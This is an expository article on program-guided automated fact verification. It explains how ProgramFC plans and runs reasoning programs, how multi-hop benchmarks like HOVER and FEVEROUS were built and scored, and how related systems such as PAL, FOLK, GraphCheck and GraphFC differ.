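# Program-guided fact verification and its points of failure

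## Checking a claim against evidence

Fact verification means deciding whether a statement agrees with a body of evidence. Computer scientists have tried to automate it since the mid-2010s, at first because of false stories spreading online, and lately also because language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, produce fluent but false statements. One approach is program-guided fact verification, in which a language model writes a short program of checking steps and other modules carry them out. The best-known system of this kind is ProgramFC, which Pan, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning*.

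A claim is a statement to be checked, and evidence is text that bears on whether it is true. In this line of research, the evidence nearly always consists of passages from Wikipedia. The system returns a verdict, usually "supported" or "not supported", though some papers use "true" and "false" instead. *A Graph-based Verification Framework for Fact-Checking* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the task as a function that takes a claim and its evidence and returns one of two labels.

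Most systems check a claim by retrieving documents that look relevant, selecting the most important passages, and predicting a verdict from them, according to *Verify-in-the-Graph* (Pham, Nguyen and Bui, 2025). *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) lists nine stages in professional fact-checking, from monitoring public debate to correcting published verdicts, and finds that automated systems cover only some of them. ProgramFC and similar systems cover even fewer, since they are given a claim that is already written out.

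### A claim that needs three documents

Pan and colleagues explain their method with the false claim "Both James Cameron and the director of the film Interstellar were born in ...". Cameron was born in Canada, but Christopher Nolan, who directed *Interstellar*, was born in London. Someone checking the claim on Wikipedia would open the article on *Interstellar* to find its director, then the articles on Nolan and Cameron to find their birthplaces. Probably no page compares the two men's birthplaces, so the checker has to combine facts from the three articles.

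Researchers call a claim like this multi-hop. A hop is one piece of linked evidence, in practice one Wikipedia article, so this is a three-hop claim. *GraphCheck* (Jeon and Lee, 2025) calls the phrase "the director of the film Interstellar" a latent entity, meaning a person or thing that the claim describes without naming. Latent entities make searching hard. The claim doesn't contain the name "Nolan", so a search engine given the whole claim as its query is unlikely to rank his article near the top.

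*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which three passages verify the claim "The founder of Acme was born in France": Mira founded Acme, Mira comes from Alder, and Alder is a French city. The passage about Alder shares no content word with the claim except the name of the country, so nobody would know to look for it before learning that Mira is the founder and comes from Alder. The order of the lookups therefore matters as well as their number.

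A checker needs all three facts to support the claim about the directors but only two to reject it, because Nolan's birthplace makes the claim false wherever Cameron was born.

### With documents, with a search engine, or from memory

Researchers test verifiers in three settings, which differ in what the system can consult. In the gold-evidence setting, they give it the documents that settle the claim, which in the running example are the articles on *Interstellar*, Nolan and Cameron. In the open-book setting, the system must find its own evidence in a large collection such as Wikipedia. In the closed-book setting, it receives only the claim and must rely on what the language model learned in training.

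The gold-evidence setting tests reading and reasoning. The open-book setting also tests search, so the drop in score between the two roughly measures how much imperfect search lowers performance. Jeon and Lee add a mixed setting, in which the model receives the gold documents along with some search results, so it has all the evidence it needs plus some irrelevant text. The closed-book setting matters because the test claims come from Wikipedia, which language models were almost certainly trained on. Models can use what they memorized in the other settings too. Jeon and Lee suspect this happens when the search results are incomplete but the model still gets the verdict right.

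A single score for the whole system does not show which step failed. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honoring what workers have done for the country's prosperity. The search returned the right sentence, and the model correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the sentence refuted the claim, but it then gave the verdict "supported". An automatic check found no supporting passage for that verdict and changed it to "not enough information". The accuracy score counts this as one error, so a developer who looks only at the score might well try to improve the search engine, even though the search had worked.

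### Where the test claims come from

HOVER is the main test set for this kind of system. Jiang, Bordia and colleagues built it (*HoVer*, 2020) because more than 87 percent of the claims in FEVER, the large Wikipedia benchmark of 2018, need only one article. They paid annotators to rewrite question-and-answer pairs from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two Wikipedia articles, as two-hop claims. To lengthen a claim, an annotator replaced a name with a description taken from another article. In a claim that Patrick Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion in a NASCAR series, Carpentier became "The Rookie of The Year in the 1997 CART season", and the Ford Fusion then became "the model of car Trevor Bayne drives". Each substitution adds an article to the evidence and removes a useful search term.

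The false claims are altered versions of the true ones. Annotators negated a claim or made it more specific or more general, and software swapped in other words or names. The original two-hop claims counted as supported from the start. Five annotators labeled every other claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and the team kept those on which at least three agreed.

The line between "refuted" and "not enough information" was hard to draw. One of the team's examples is the claim "Christian Bale starred in a 2010 movie directed by an American director", where the evidence describes a Bale film by an English director. That contradicts the word "American", but Bale could have made another film that year with an American. When a further annotator relabeled 100 claims, only 63 percent of the labels matched the majority's. The team therefore merged the two labels into "not supported",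 and agreement rose to 90 percent. After the merger, a checker that never finds Nolan's article and answers "not supported" for lack of evidence is still scored as correct on the running example, though for the wrong reason.

Results on HOVER nearly always refer to its validation set, because the test set on the HoVer project page has no labels. The validation set has 4,000 claims (1,126 two-hop, 1,835 three-hop and 1,039 four-hop), half of them supported. People given the evidence agreed with 90 percent of the labels on a sample of 100 claims, and Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, judged 19 of 300 sampled HOVER claims to be ambiguous. The wording of a claim also hints at its label. BERT, an earlier language model that Jiang and colleagues trained on the claims without evidence, picked the right label 63.7 percent of the time.

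FEVEROUS, by Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021), has 87,026 claims, whose evidence may be in sentences, table cells or both. An annotator received four consecutive sentences or a table from a Wikipedia page and wrote three claims: one using only that material, one that also used information beyond it, and one that altered an earlier claim. Another person then searched Wikipedia and labeled each claim without knowing what the writer had intended. The labels are supported, refuted and not enough information, and only about 5 percent of claims have the last. FEVEROUS has a looser standard for refuting a claim than HOVER seems to, judging by the Bale claim. It counts "Shakira is Canadian" as refuted by a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer, because a reader would feel misled.

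ProgramFC handles only text, so Pan and colleagues selected the 2,962 claims in the FEVEROUS validation set that need only sentences as evidence, and named this subset FEVEROUS-S. Its claims are simpler than HOVER's, according to *Navigating the Noisy Crowd* (2024). However, there is more text to search. For HOVER, a system searches the introductory sections of 5.2 million Wikipedia pages as of October 2017; for FEVEROUS-S, it searches 5.4 million full articles as of December 2020.

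The third set, *EX-FEVER* (2023), contains just over 61,000 two-hop and three-hop claims, each with a written explanation of its label. Annotators took a statement from one article and replaced a phrase in it with a description from an article linked from the first. For example, in a sentence about "Bohemian Rhapsody", they replaced the album title *A Night at the Opera* with a description of the album by its release date. To make refuted claims, they swapped a name, reversed a comparison or a date, or added a negation. A third of the claims lack enough information by design, and Jeon and Lee left these out to match HOVER's labels. They also point out that EX-FEVER claims stay very close to the wording of their source articles. This helps any method that keeps the claim in its original form, and makes the set a weaker test of how a system would handle claims that people phrase in their own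 way.

None of these claims circulated as a rumor or came from a politician. Aly and colleagues acknowledge that FEVEROUS omits cherry-picking, or using a true fact out of context to mislead. The other two datasets omit it too.

### Searching and prompting

The open-book experiments on ProgramFC use BM25, a standard keyword search method. It scores a passage by the query words that appear in it, gives more weight to rare words, and corrects for length so that long passages do not score higher merely because they contain more words. Pan and colleagues kept the ten highest-scoring paragraphs and measured search quality by recall at 10, the share of the gold paragraphs that appear among those ten. If the ten included the paragraphs on *Interstellar* and Cameron but not the one on Nolan, recall at 10 would be two thirds.

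Verifying a true claim usually requires the full set of evidence articles, and keyword search on the whole claim rarely finds them all when the claim requires many hops. Jiang and colleagues tested this on supported claims with a search method similar to BM25. The top 100 results included every necessary article for 80 percent of two-hop claims, 39 percent of three-hop claims and about 16 percent of four-hop claims.

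Direct prompting gives a language model the claim, and any evidence, in one prompt and asks for the verdict in a single call. For FLAN-T5, the Google model that Pan and colleagues used, the question is "Is it true that [claim]? True or False?" Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its reasoning in ordinary sentences before it answers. In both methods one model does everything, whereas ProgramFC assigns the steps to separate modules.

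Few-shot prompting means putting a few solved examples into the prompt so that the model picks up the task without further training. Pan and colleagues allowed 20 examples for each system they compared. Even strong models benefit. When Seo and colleagues gave nine examples to each of 12 language models, all but one scored higher.

### Scoring the verdicts

Most of the studies report macro-F1, which is easiest to follow on real numbers. Jeon and Lee ran direct prompting on the 1,126 two-hop claims of HOVER, using a mid-sized FLAN-T5 and five retrieved documents per claim. Their published figures imply this count:

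| | Label: supported | Label: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict: supported | 393 | 173 | 566 |
| Verdict: not supported | 128 | 432 | 560 |
| Total | 521 | 605 | 1,126 |

The model answered "supported" 566 times and was right 393 times, a precision of 69 percent. 521 claims were actually supported, so its recall was 393 out of 521, or 75 percent. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is twice the number of correct answers divided by the sum of the two totals, or 2 × 393 / (566 + 521) = 0.723. The same calculation for "not supported" gives 2 × 432 / (560 + 605) = 0.742. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.732, which papers print as 73.2.

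Accuracy on the same table is 73.3 percent, so the choice of measure hardly matters when the labels are balanced, but it does when they are unbalanced. If 90 of 100 claims were true, a system that always answered "supported" would have an accuracy of 90 percent and a macro-F1 of about 47. On HOVER, tossing a coin for each claim gives a macro-F1 of about 50, which is the baseline for the scores.

Small differences between scores may be due to which claims happen to be in the test set. For a system that gets about 60 percent of the 1,039 four-hop claims right, the standard error of its accuracy is roughly 1.5 points. Some studies use fewer claims to save money. Pham and colleagues, for example, sampled 200 from each hop group, which raises the standard error to about 3.5 points.

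## How a reasoning program is written and run

In ProgramFC, a language model called the planner writes the reasoning program. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program one step at a time, calling a separate module for each. The planner receives the claim but no evidence, and it finishes writing before the first step runs, so it cannot change the program if a step returns an unexpected answer.

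### The form of a program

For the claim about James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar*, the program has four steps:

```
S1   fact_1   = Verify("James Cameron was born in Canada.")
S2   answer_1 = Question("Who is the director of the film Interstellar?")
S3   fact_2   = Verify("{answer_1} was born in Canada.")
S4   label    = Predict(fact_1 and fact_2)
```

Pan and colleagues define a program as a list of steps P = [S₁, …, Sₙ]. Each step is a triple Sᵢ = (fᵢ, Aᵢ, Vᵢ), where fᵢ is the sub-task function that the step calls, Aᵢ is the argument (the text or expression passed to the function), and Vᵢ is the variable that stores the result. In S₂, the function is `Question`, the argument is the question about the film's director, and the variable is `answer_1`.

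An argument can contain variables from any earlier step. The planner can therefore write S₃ without knowing who directed *Interstellar*, using the marker `{answer_1}` in place of the name. The last variable must hold true or false, because its value is the verdict.

A program is written in Python-like notation but has no loops or branches, and the arguments of `Question` and `Verify` are plain English sentences.

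Claims that leave more entities unnamed need longer programs. One HOVER claim says that a film Buddy Baker scored in 1975 is a Walt Disney film and that it came before the film in which Bruce M. Fischer appeared as Mr. Coogar, but it names neither film. The planner wrote a question to find each title and stored the answers in `answer_1` and `answer_2`. It also wrote two checks, one that `answer_1` is a Disney film and one that `answer_1` came before `answer_2`. Both checks depend on identifying Baker's film correctly.

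### The planner and its prompt

The planner in the original system is Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on computer code. Such models had already proved good at turning ordinary language into database queries or Python. Pan and colleagues prompted Codex without training it further. The prompt begins with an instruction that names the three functions and the purpose of each, followed by twenty worked examples, each with a claim and a program for it. It ends with the new claim and the first line of a Python function, `def program():`, which Codex completes to produce the program. The researchers chose twenty examples as a compromise between showing many types of reasoning and staying within Codex's input limit.

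The researchers wrote the examples by hand, and the examples largely determine what the programs look like. In the HOVER prompt, eleven of the twenty programs contain at least one `Question` step, and the other nine only split the claim into simpler statements. Ten programs end in a single fact, and ten join two facts with "and". No example uses "or" or "not" in its last step, although `Predict` accepts both. When a claim contains a negation, the example puts it inside a check. For the claim that *Gael* and *Fitness* do not come from the same country of publication, the program looks up both countries and then has `Verify` judge whether the two "are not the same country". The prompt gives Codex no example of a claim that denies that two statements are both true.

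The published prompt for FEVEROUS-S has 12 examples, although the paper gives the number as 20, and none of them calls `Question`. All 12 programs split the claim into statements, check each one, and join the results with "and". One claim, about the Chilean boxer Alfredo Cornejo Cuevas, appears twice with different splits. The claims in this prompt name their subjects, so the programs have no latent entities to look up. The instruction mentions `Question`, so Codex can still call it, but it probably seldom does for FEVEROUS-S claims. If so, ProgramFC on FEVEROUS-S mostly splits a claim into parts and checks each part without using answers from earlier steps.

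Codex writes a program piece by piece, drawing each from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draws favor the most likely piece. At a temperature of 0, the model always takes the most likely piece, and at 1 it draws in proportion to its own probabilities. ProgramFC uses 0.7, so repeated runs on the same claim can produce different programs.

A planner that learns from these examples mostly follows the sentence structure of the claim. This works for HOVER and FEVEROUS, where, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, the wording of most claims already shows how to split them, but not for a claim like "Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop". A checker has to ask when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented, and neither question appears in the wording. In preliminary tests on such claims, Codex struggled to write correct programs.

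Other models can replace Codex as the planner. Jeon and Lee used OpenAI's GPT-4o when they re-ran ProgramFC to compare it with GraphCheck. The definition of a program and the three functions do not depend on which model writes the steps.

### The functions Question, Verify and Predict

`Question` takes a question and returns an answer as text. It uses FLAN-T5, which was trained on more than 1,800 tasks. The prompt contains the evidence, the question, and the words "The answer is:", which FLAN-T5 completes. In the closed-book setting, the prompt leaves out the evidence. In the open-book setting, the system searches for evidence separately at each step.

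`Verify` takes a simple statement and returns true or false. It also uses FLAN-T5, with the same true-or-false question as direct prompting. A `Verify` step is therefore direct prompting applied to a sub-claim. ProgramFC adds two steps, choosing the sub-claims and filling in the missing names.

`Predict` takes a logical expression over earlier variables and computes its value with the operations AND, OR and NOT. It uses no language model.

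The paper is slightly unclear about which size of FLAN-T5 it used. The appendix describes an "XXL" model with 3 billion parameters, but elsewhere the paper lists XL at 3 billion and XXL at 11 billion. Jeon and Lee used XL to match the original setup.

The planner can write a program without details of how its functions are implemented. Pan and colleagues move from the gold-evidence setting to the open-book setting by changing only the evidence that `Question` and `Verify` receive, and the same programs still run. At least one later system, *Program-Guided Refinement with Debate*, keeps the same three functions and adds language-model agents that discuss a program and correct its errors.

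### Running the example line by line

The interpreter reads the steps in order. For each one it replaces any variable markers in the argument with the stored values, calls the function, and stores the result. This is what happens with the four-step program above:

| Step | Argument after substitution | Module | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | "James Cameron was born in Canada." | FLAN-T5, as `Verify` | `fact_1` = true |
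| S₂ | "Who is the director of the film Interstellar?" | FLAN-T5, as `Question` | `answer_1` = "Christopher Nolan" |
| S₃ | "Christopher Nolan was born in Canada." | FLAN-T5, as `Verify` | `fact_2` = false |
| S₄ | true and false | Boolean formula | `label` = false |

The argument of S₁ contains no marker, so the interpreter passes it on unchanged. FLAN-T5 receives the evidence and the question of whether it is true that James Cameron was born in Canada, and it answers "True". In S₂ it reads the evidence again and returns the director's name.

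In S₃ the interpreter replaces the marker `{answer_1}` with "Christopher Nolan". The resulting sentence appears in neither the claim nor the program Codex wrote. FLAN-T5 judges it like any other statement, with no indication that the name came from an earlier answer or of how confident that answer was, because only the answer's text passes between steps.

In S₄, `Predict` evaluates "true and false" as false, so the system correctly returns the verdict that the evidence does not support the claim. Since `fact_2` alone makes the formula false, the verdict would be the same whatever the check on Cameron in S₁ returned.

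### Five programs and a vote

Different programs can check the same claim. In their conference slides, Pan and colleagues also break the *Interstellar* example into a chain of questions about where Cameron was born, who directed the film, and where the director was born. A program based on these questions would call `Question` to find the two birthplaces and then test whether both are in Canada.

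ProgramFC uses this variety by having Codex write N programs for the same claim, running each one, and taking the majority verdict. The main version has N = 5, so three matching verdicts decide and a tie is impossible. Pan and colleagues took the idea from question answering, where other researchers had found that an answer is more trustworthy when several lines of reasoning lead to it. They also tested a single program (N = 1).

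The vote counts only final verdicts, so a program that reaches its verdict through an error counts as much as a sound one. For example, one program might return "not supported" because it found Nolan and his birthplace, while another returns the same verdict because FLAN-T5 wrongly judged that Cameron was born outside Canada.

In the original experiments, using five programs instead of one raised macro-F1 by about one point on average across the eight combinations of test set and evidence setting. Sampling several programs can make up for a badly written one, but every program calls the same FLAN-T5, so voting does little to correct a mistake that FLAN-T5 makes every time. ProgramFC also takes about four to five times as long as a single call to FLAN-T5, because it calls a large model to write the program and then further models to run it.

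### What is exact and what is a guess

Only a small part of the process is exact computation. The interpreter runs the steps in order, substitutes stored answers for markers, and evaluates the Boolean formula. The system then counts the votes. These operations always produce the same verdict from the same programs and intermediate answers.

Everything else comes from a language model, which produces likely text with no guarantee that it is right. Codex splits the claim, words each step, and chooses where to use each earlier answer. FLAN-T5 answers the questions and labels each statement true or false. In the open-book setting, the keyword search also follows a fixed formula, but the words in its queries come from the models.

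Codex also writes the formula in the last step. `Predict` evaluates this formula without error but does not correct mistakes in it.

Comparisons in ProgramFC are also predictions, because its `Verify` function uses FLAN-T5 even for numbers and dates that a line of Python could compare without error. To check the claim that Thomas Friedman has won more Pulitzer Prizes than Colson Whitehead, one example program asks for each writer's number of prizes and then calls `Verify` on "{answer_1} is more than {answer_2}." Another checks whether the mathematician Vladimir Arnold died after Georg Cantor by passing `Verify` a sentence with two dates in it. The advantage of using FLAN-T5 is that `Verify` also works when an answer comes back as "three times" instead of "3", which would break a numerical comparison.

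### Programs before ProgramFC

Other systems that use programs to answer questions or check claims divide the work between rules and models differently. In an early example, *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) used reusable modules to build a different neural network for each question about an image. Grammar-parsing software reads the question and determines the layout of the modules. For the question "Is there a red shape above a circle?", one module locates red shapes and another locates circles. A third shifts attention from the circles to the area above them, a fourth finds where that area overlaps the red shapes, and the last reports whether anything is there.

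Like a neural module network, ProgramFC has a small set of functions and arranges them anew for each input. A neural module passes on a heatmap, a grid of numbers showing which regions of the image matter, whereas a ProgramFC step passes on a name or a true-or-false value that a person can read and check. Andreas and colleagues call their method "crucially not logical" because the computation runs on continuous numbers and only the final answer is discrete. They also trained the modules together on question-answer pairs, while ProgramFC uses existing models as they are. Their system also has a second network that reads the question and contributes its own prediction, such as "brown" for the color of a bear, which helps when the image is poor.

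Later versions relied less on hand-built parsing. *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (2016) describes a system that learns to choose the layout along with the modules and also answers questions from databases of facts. In *Learning to Reason* (2017), Hu, Andreas and colleagues dropped the parser and had a network predict the layout directly. On CLEVR, a set of image questions that need several reasoning steps, their system made nearly 50 percent fewer errors than the best methods without modules.

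Researchers used programs to verify facts before large language models could write them. In *TabFact*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) collected 118,000 statements about Wikipedia tables and labeled each as entailed or refuted by its table. Their Latent Program Algorithm checks statements using programs built from about 50 hand-written functions, such as ones that count rows, find the largest value in a column, or compare two numbers. To check that a table lists three Democratic members of Congress, a program would keep the rows with "democratic" in the party column, count them, and test whether the count equals 3.

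The software writes these programs without a language model. It first matches phrases in the statement to cells of the table, and uses trigger words to narrow down the functions, so that "more" brings in the function for "greater than". It then combines functions systematically until it has over 50 candidate programs or the programs exceed seven steps. Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to rank the candidates, and the top-ranked one gives the verdict. The programs are "latent" because the training data contain the verdict for each statement but not the program that leads to it. During training, every candidate that returns the right verdict counts as a good program.

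This rule also rewards wrong programs that happen to return the correct label. Chen and colleagues examined 100 statements and found that the phrase matching was correct for 58 percent of them. The search found the true program in 51 percent of those cases. The candidates therefore included the true program for less than 30 percent of the statements, yet the system gave the right verdict 65 percent of the time. Many of the right verdicts must have come from wrong programs, which the paper calls spurious. Such accidents happen easily because a verdict has only two possible values, and ProgramFC has the same weakness.

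In the table system, every step runs exactly, and the uncertainty lies in the phrase matching and the choice of program. But a fixed set of functions covers only what its designers thought of. Chen and colleagues give the example of a tennis score of "7-5, 6-4", which none of their functions could count as two wins. In ProgramFC, by contrast, `Question` and `Verify` accept any English sentence, but either one can return a wrong answer.

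Some researchers moved from running the table programs for a verdict to feeding them into a neural network as additional input. *Logic-level Evidence Retrieval and Graph-based Verification Network for Table-based Fact Verification* (2021) lists several such systems from 2020. One of them, ProgVGAT, first uses fixed templates to turn each program into sentences.

The work closest to program-guided fact verification in time and method is *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), short for "program-aided language models", which deals with arithmetic. *PAL* gave Codex a word problem and had it write Python code instead of an answer. In one example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The code stores the three numbers, multiplies the number of bagels by their price, and subtracts the result from 23. The Python interpreter runs the code and computes that Olivia has $8 left.

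The work is split this way because language models often break a problem down correctly and then miscalculate. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Codex solved 72.0 percent by writing programs and 65.6 percent with chain-of-thought prompting. Gao and colleagues then replaced one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits. Codex still solved 61.2 percent by writing programs, but only 23.1 percent with chain-of-thought prompting. In 16 of 25 cases they compared by hand, the written reasoning was almost identical for small and large numbers, which suggests that arithmetic caused most of the errors.

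In PAL, a language model writes a program and an interpreter runs it, so if the program is right, the answer is right. ProgramFC also separates planning from execution, and even uses the same planner, but an interpreter can't look up a film's director. Its functions therefore have to be language models, which can make mistakes, so even a correct program can return a wrong verdict.

### FOLK: logical notation without an interpreter

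A few months after ProgramFC, Wang and Shu (2023), in *Explainable Claim Verification via Knowledge-Grounded Reasoning with Large Language Models*, presented FOLK, which writes a claim as a formula of first-order logic. The formula consists of predicates, or named relations with their arguments in parentheses. A row of three colons and an instruction in English follow each predicate. In this notation, the running example would look roughly like this:

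```
Direct(the director, Interstellar) ::: Verify the director of Interstellar
Born(James Cameron, Canada)        ::: Verify James Cameron was born in Canada
Born(the director, Canada)         ::: Verify the director of Interstellar was born in Canada
```

The claim C is the conjunction of its predicates, C = p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ … ∧ pₙ, where ∧ means "and". FOLK labels the claim as supported only if every predicate is true.

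GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that FOLK uses, writes the predicates and a list of follow-up questions. The system sends each question to Google and takes the top result as the answer. GPT-3.5 then receives the claim, predicates, questions and answers, and writes whether each predicate is true and why. It joins the predicates with "&&", states whether the whole formula is true, gives the verdict, and adds a short explanation for a human reader.

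FOLK has no interpreter, so GPT-3.5 does everything that ProgramFC computes by rule. It replaces "the director" with "Christopher Nolan" when it writes out its judgments, and it decides whether the conjunction is true. Because it writes all the questions before Google answers any of them, a question about the birthplace goes to Google with the phrase "the director of Interstellar", which ProgramFC would already have replaced with his name.

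One of Wang and Shu's examples shows that a model can reach the right verdict and still make an error in explaining it. The claim dates the inauguration of the SportAccord World Mind Games to July 2011, and the search result gives December 2011. GPT-3.5 correctly marks the predicate false and rejects the claim, but its explanation for the reader puts the event in December 2012.

FOLK's logical notation can also omit part of a claim. The prompts for both FOLK and ProgramFC include the claim that Friedman has won more Pulitzer Prizes than Whitehead. ProgramFC has a step that compares the two numbers, but FOLK has one predicate for each writer's prizes and none for the comparison. The conjunction of the two predicates is therefore not equivalent to the claim, and GPT-3.5 has to use the original sentence to determine what to compare.

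Wang and Shu see the reliance on a language model as an advantage, because a model that judges the claim can also explain its judgment in prose. They also argue that ProgramFC is limited to a fixed collection such as Wikipedia, while FOLK can search the open web. That difference comes more from the search engine than from the programs, since ProgramFC's functions could call Google as well. A better argument for the loose notation may be that it is easier for a model to write. When Wang and Shu tried smaller models from Meta's LLaMA family, the models could not write programs from ProgramFC's prompt, so ProgramFC had to be left out of that comparison, while FOLK still ran.

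## How each step finds its evidence

When ProgramFC has to find its own evidence, each `Question` and `Verify` step searches Wikipedia with its own text as the query, including any names filled in from earlier answers. Direct prompting uses the same keyword search but runs it once, with the whole claim as the query.

### One search for the whole claim

Searching with the whole *Interstellar* claim probably finds the articles on James Cameron and the film, because the claim names both, but not the one on Christopher Nolan. His article contains "director" and "Interstellar", but so do articles about the film's actors and crew.

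Re-ranking search results with a better model doesn't help when the right documents are missing from them. Jiang and colleagues used BERT to re-rank the top 20 documents from a keyword search on HOVER claims. BERT's results got worse as the number of hops rose, largely because the right documents were often not among the 20.

Searching in several rounds works much better than searching once, and it doesn't require a program. *Baleen* (2021) describes a trained search system that runs up to four rounds per claim. For 85 percent of the supported four-hop claims in HOVER, the system's top 100 results included every necessary article, compared with about 16 percent for the single keyword search that Jiang and colleagues tested.

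### One search per step

Three steps of the *Interstellar* program need evidence:

| Step | Search query | Article that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | "James Cameron was born in Canada." | James Cameron |
| S₂ | "Who is the director of the film Interstellar?" | *Interstellar* |
| S₃ | "Christopher Nolan was born in Canada." | Christopher Nolan |

Each query is about the subject of one article, and the query for S₃ contains the name missing from the claim. That query also contains a false detail, "Canada", because the claim is false. This probably does no harm here, since "Nolan" is much rarer in Wikipedia than "Canada" and so counts for more in the search.

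Pan and colleagues compared recall at 10 for the two methods. For ProgramFC, they pooled the paragraphs from all steps and counted only the top ten, so a program with several searches could not score higher just by returning more text. Step-by-step search had higher recall on every test set, and the largest improvement was 37.1 percent, on four-hop claims.

The 37.1 percent gain in recall from step-by-step search is probably relative, not a gain in percentage points. The paper's text doesn't give the recall values, but its other percentages are relative. For example, it reports a 14.9 percent improvement in macro-F1 on four-hop claims with gold evidence, where the score rose 8.7 points, from 58.08 to 66.75. If a single search found, say, 40 percent of the gold paragraphs, step-by-step search would find about 55 percent with a relative gain of 37.1 percent, or about 77 percent with a gain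 of 37.1 points.

Recall does not show how many claims had complete evidence. Because the results are pooled, it also doesn't show whether a paragraph reached the step that needed it. The paper doesn't explain how paragraphs from different searches were ranked against each other, and BM25 scores from different queries are not directly comparable.

When ProgramFC checks a claim, each step reads its own ten paragraphs. Pham and colleagues re-ran the system with a Llama model and counted an average of 2.4 searches per two-hop claim and 4.0 per four-hop claim. At ten paragraphs per search, a typical program for a four-hop claim would read up to 40 paragraphs, four times as many as direct prompting. Some of ProgramFC's advantage over direct prompting may therefore come from reading more text.

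### Evidence in the gold setting

With gold evidence, no search is needed. Pan and colleagues define this evidence for the claim as a whole and describe no procedure for choosing documents for each step, so every step apparently reads the same text. When FLAN-T5 checks whether Cameron was born in Canada, it also has the paragraphs on *Interstellar* and Nolan in its input.

When the gold documents are supplied, a program can help only by making the questions easier to answer. Vague wording also matters less. If a step contains the phrase "this album" and the gold documents describe only one album, FLAN-T5 can still identify it. A search engine given the same phrase has almost nothing to match.

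The GraphFC system, by Huang and colleagues, selects evidence for each step. A language model rewrites the documents as triples, short statements made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Mark Ronson, produced, *Arabia Mountain*". It also turns the claim into triples and checks them one at a time. Each check uses the full original text, plus only those evidence triples that mention the same named people or things as the claim triple. Scores on HOVER fell when the researchers removed the evidence triples, with the largest drop on four-hop claims. They also fell when the researchers removed the original text instead, presumably because the triples leave out details that some checks need.

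### Entities that the claim does not name

Latent entities make the order of the searches important. ProgramFC's planner fixes this order before any search runs, and the planner tends to follow the order of the sentences in the claim. One HOVER claim gives the birth date of the producer of a bluegrass album, then says that the album inspired a musical and that Carmen Cusack originated a character in the musical. A human checker would start with Cusack, the only person the claim names, to find the musical, then the album, then its producer.

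Codex's program instead starts with the question "Which record producer produced the bluegrass album?" The question contains no name to search for, and thousands of albums fit the description. Pan and colleagues list the program among their examples of errors, but their corrected version keeps this question and changes only later steps.

### GraphCheck: trying several orders

GraphCheck, by Jeon and Lee, doesn't commit to one order. GPT-4o turns the claim into triples and puts a numbered placeholder wherever the claim describes something without naming it. Their example is a claim about a musician in Tall Birds who plays percussion for a band that formed in Issaquah, Washington. The musician is Davey Brozowski and the band is Modest Mouse, but the claim names neither. Its triples would look roughly like this:

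```
Latent entities
  (ENT1) | is                    | the musician
  (ENT2) | is                    | a band
Triples
  (ENT1) | is part of            | Tall Birds
  (ENT1) | is a percussionist for | (ENT2)
  (ENT2) | formed in             | Issaquah, Washington
```

The upper part keeps information that would otherwise disappear when a placeholder replaces the words "the musician".

GraphCheck then replaces the placeholders with names, one at a time. For each placeholder, it joins all the triples that contain it into a search query. FLAN-T5 receives the retrieved documents and the same triples, with a blank in place of the entity it has to identify. Any other entity that is still unknown appears as a description, such as "the band". Jeon and Lee call this infilling because the model fills a gap in a text rather than answering a question.

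When GraphCheck started with the musician, FLAN-T5 wrongly filled the blank with "Randall Nieman", and this name was then used in the search for the band. "Tall Birds" is a poor search term because it also matches pages about actual birds, while "Issaquah, Washington" is a much better one. When GraphCheck started with the band, FLAN-T5 found Modest Mouse, and with that name in the next query it correctly identified Brozowski.

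The *n* latent entities in a claim can be identified in *n*! possible orders, which is 2 for two entities, 6 for three and 24 for four. GraphCheck tries at most five orders, chosen at random. If only one of the 24 orders led to the right names, GraphCheck would try it about 21 percent of the time, but several orders probably work for most claims.

For each order, GraphCheck checks every completed triple separately, with its own search. An order supports the claim only if all its triples pass, and GraphCheck accepts the claim if at least one order supports it:

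verdict = (all triples pass in order 1) or (all triples pass in order 2) or …

ProgramFC takes a majority vote of its five programs, so one program that finds the right people is outvoted by four that don't. GraphCheck instead treats a failure under one order of identifying entities as weak evidence against the claim, because it may have identified the wrong entity. A success is stronger evidence for the claim, because a wrong name usually conflicts with at least one triple.

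Each extra order also adds a chance of accepting a false claim. If each order wrongly accepted 5 percent of false claims, and the errors were independent, five orders together would accept about 23 percent of them. The real increase would be smaller because the orders share the same triples and the same FLAN-T5, so their errors overlap. The benefit appears to outweigh this risk. In the open-book setting, going from one order to five raised GraphCheck's macro-F1 by 0.2 points on two-hop claims, 2.4 on three-hop claims and 3.4 on four-hop claims.

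Claims with more latent entities also need more search results. Jeon and Lee found that GraphCheck's scores on three-hop and four-hop claims kept rising as they retrieved more documents, while its score on two-hop claims leveled off and sometimes fell. Real claims aren't labeled with hop counts, so they used the number of latent entities instead. GraphCheck scored four points higher on four-hop claims when it retrieved five documents for claims without latent entities, ten for claims with one and 50 for the rest. Jeon and Lee chose these numbers to maximize the score, apparently on the same HOVER claims, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

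GraphCheck also depends on GPT-4o writing the triples correctly. According to Jeon and Lee, the triples are often wrong, for example because the model marks as latent something the claim already names.

### Starting with the fewest unknowns

GraphFC checks triples in a single order, based on how many unknowns they contain. Triples in which both the subject and the object have names come first, then those with one unknown, then those with two. Each name it finds replaces the unknown in all the remaining triples, so a triple that began with two unknowns usually has none by the time GraphFC reaches it.

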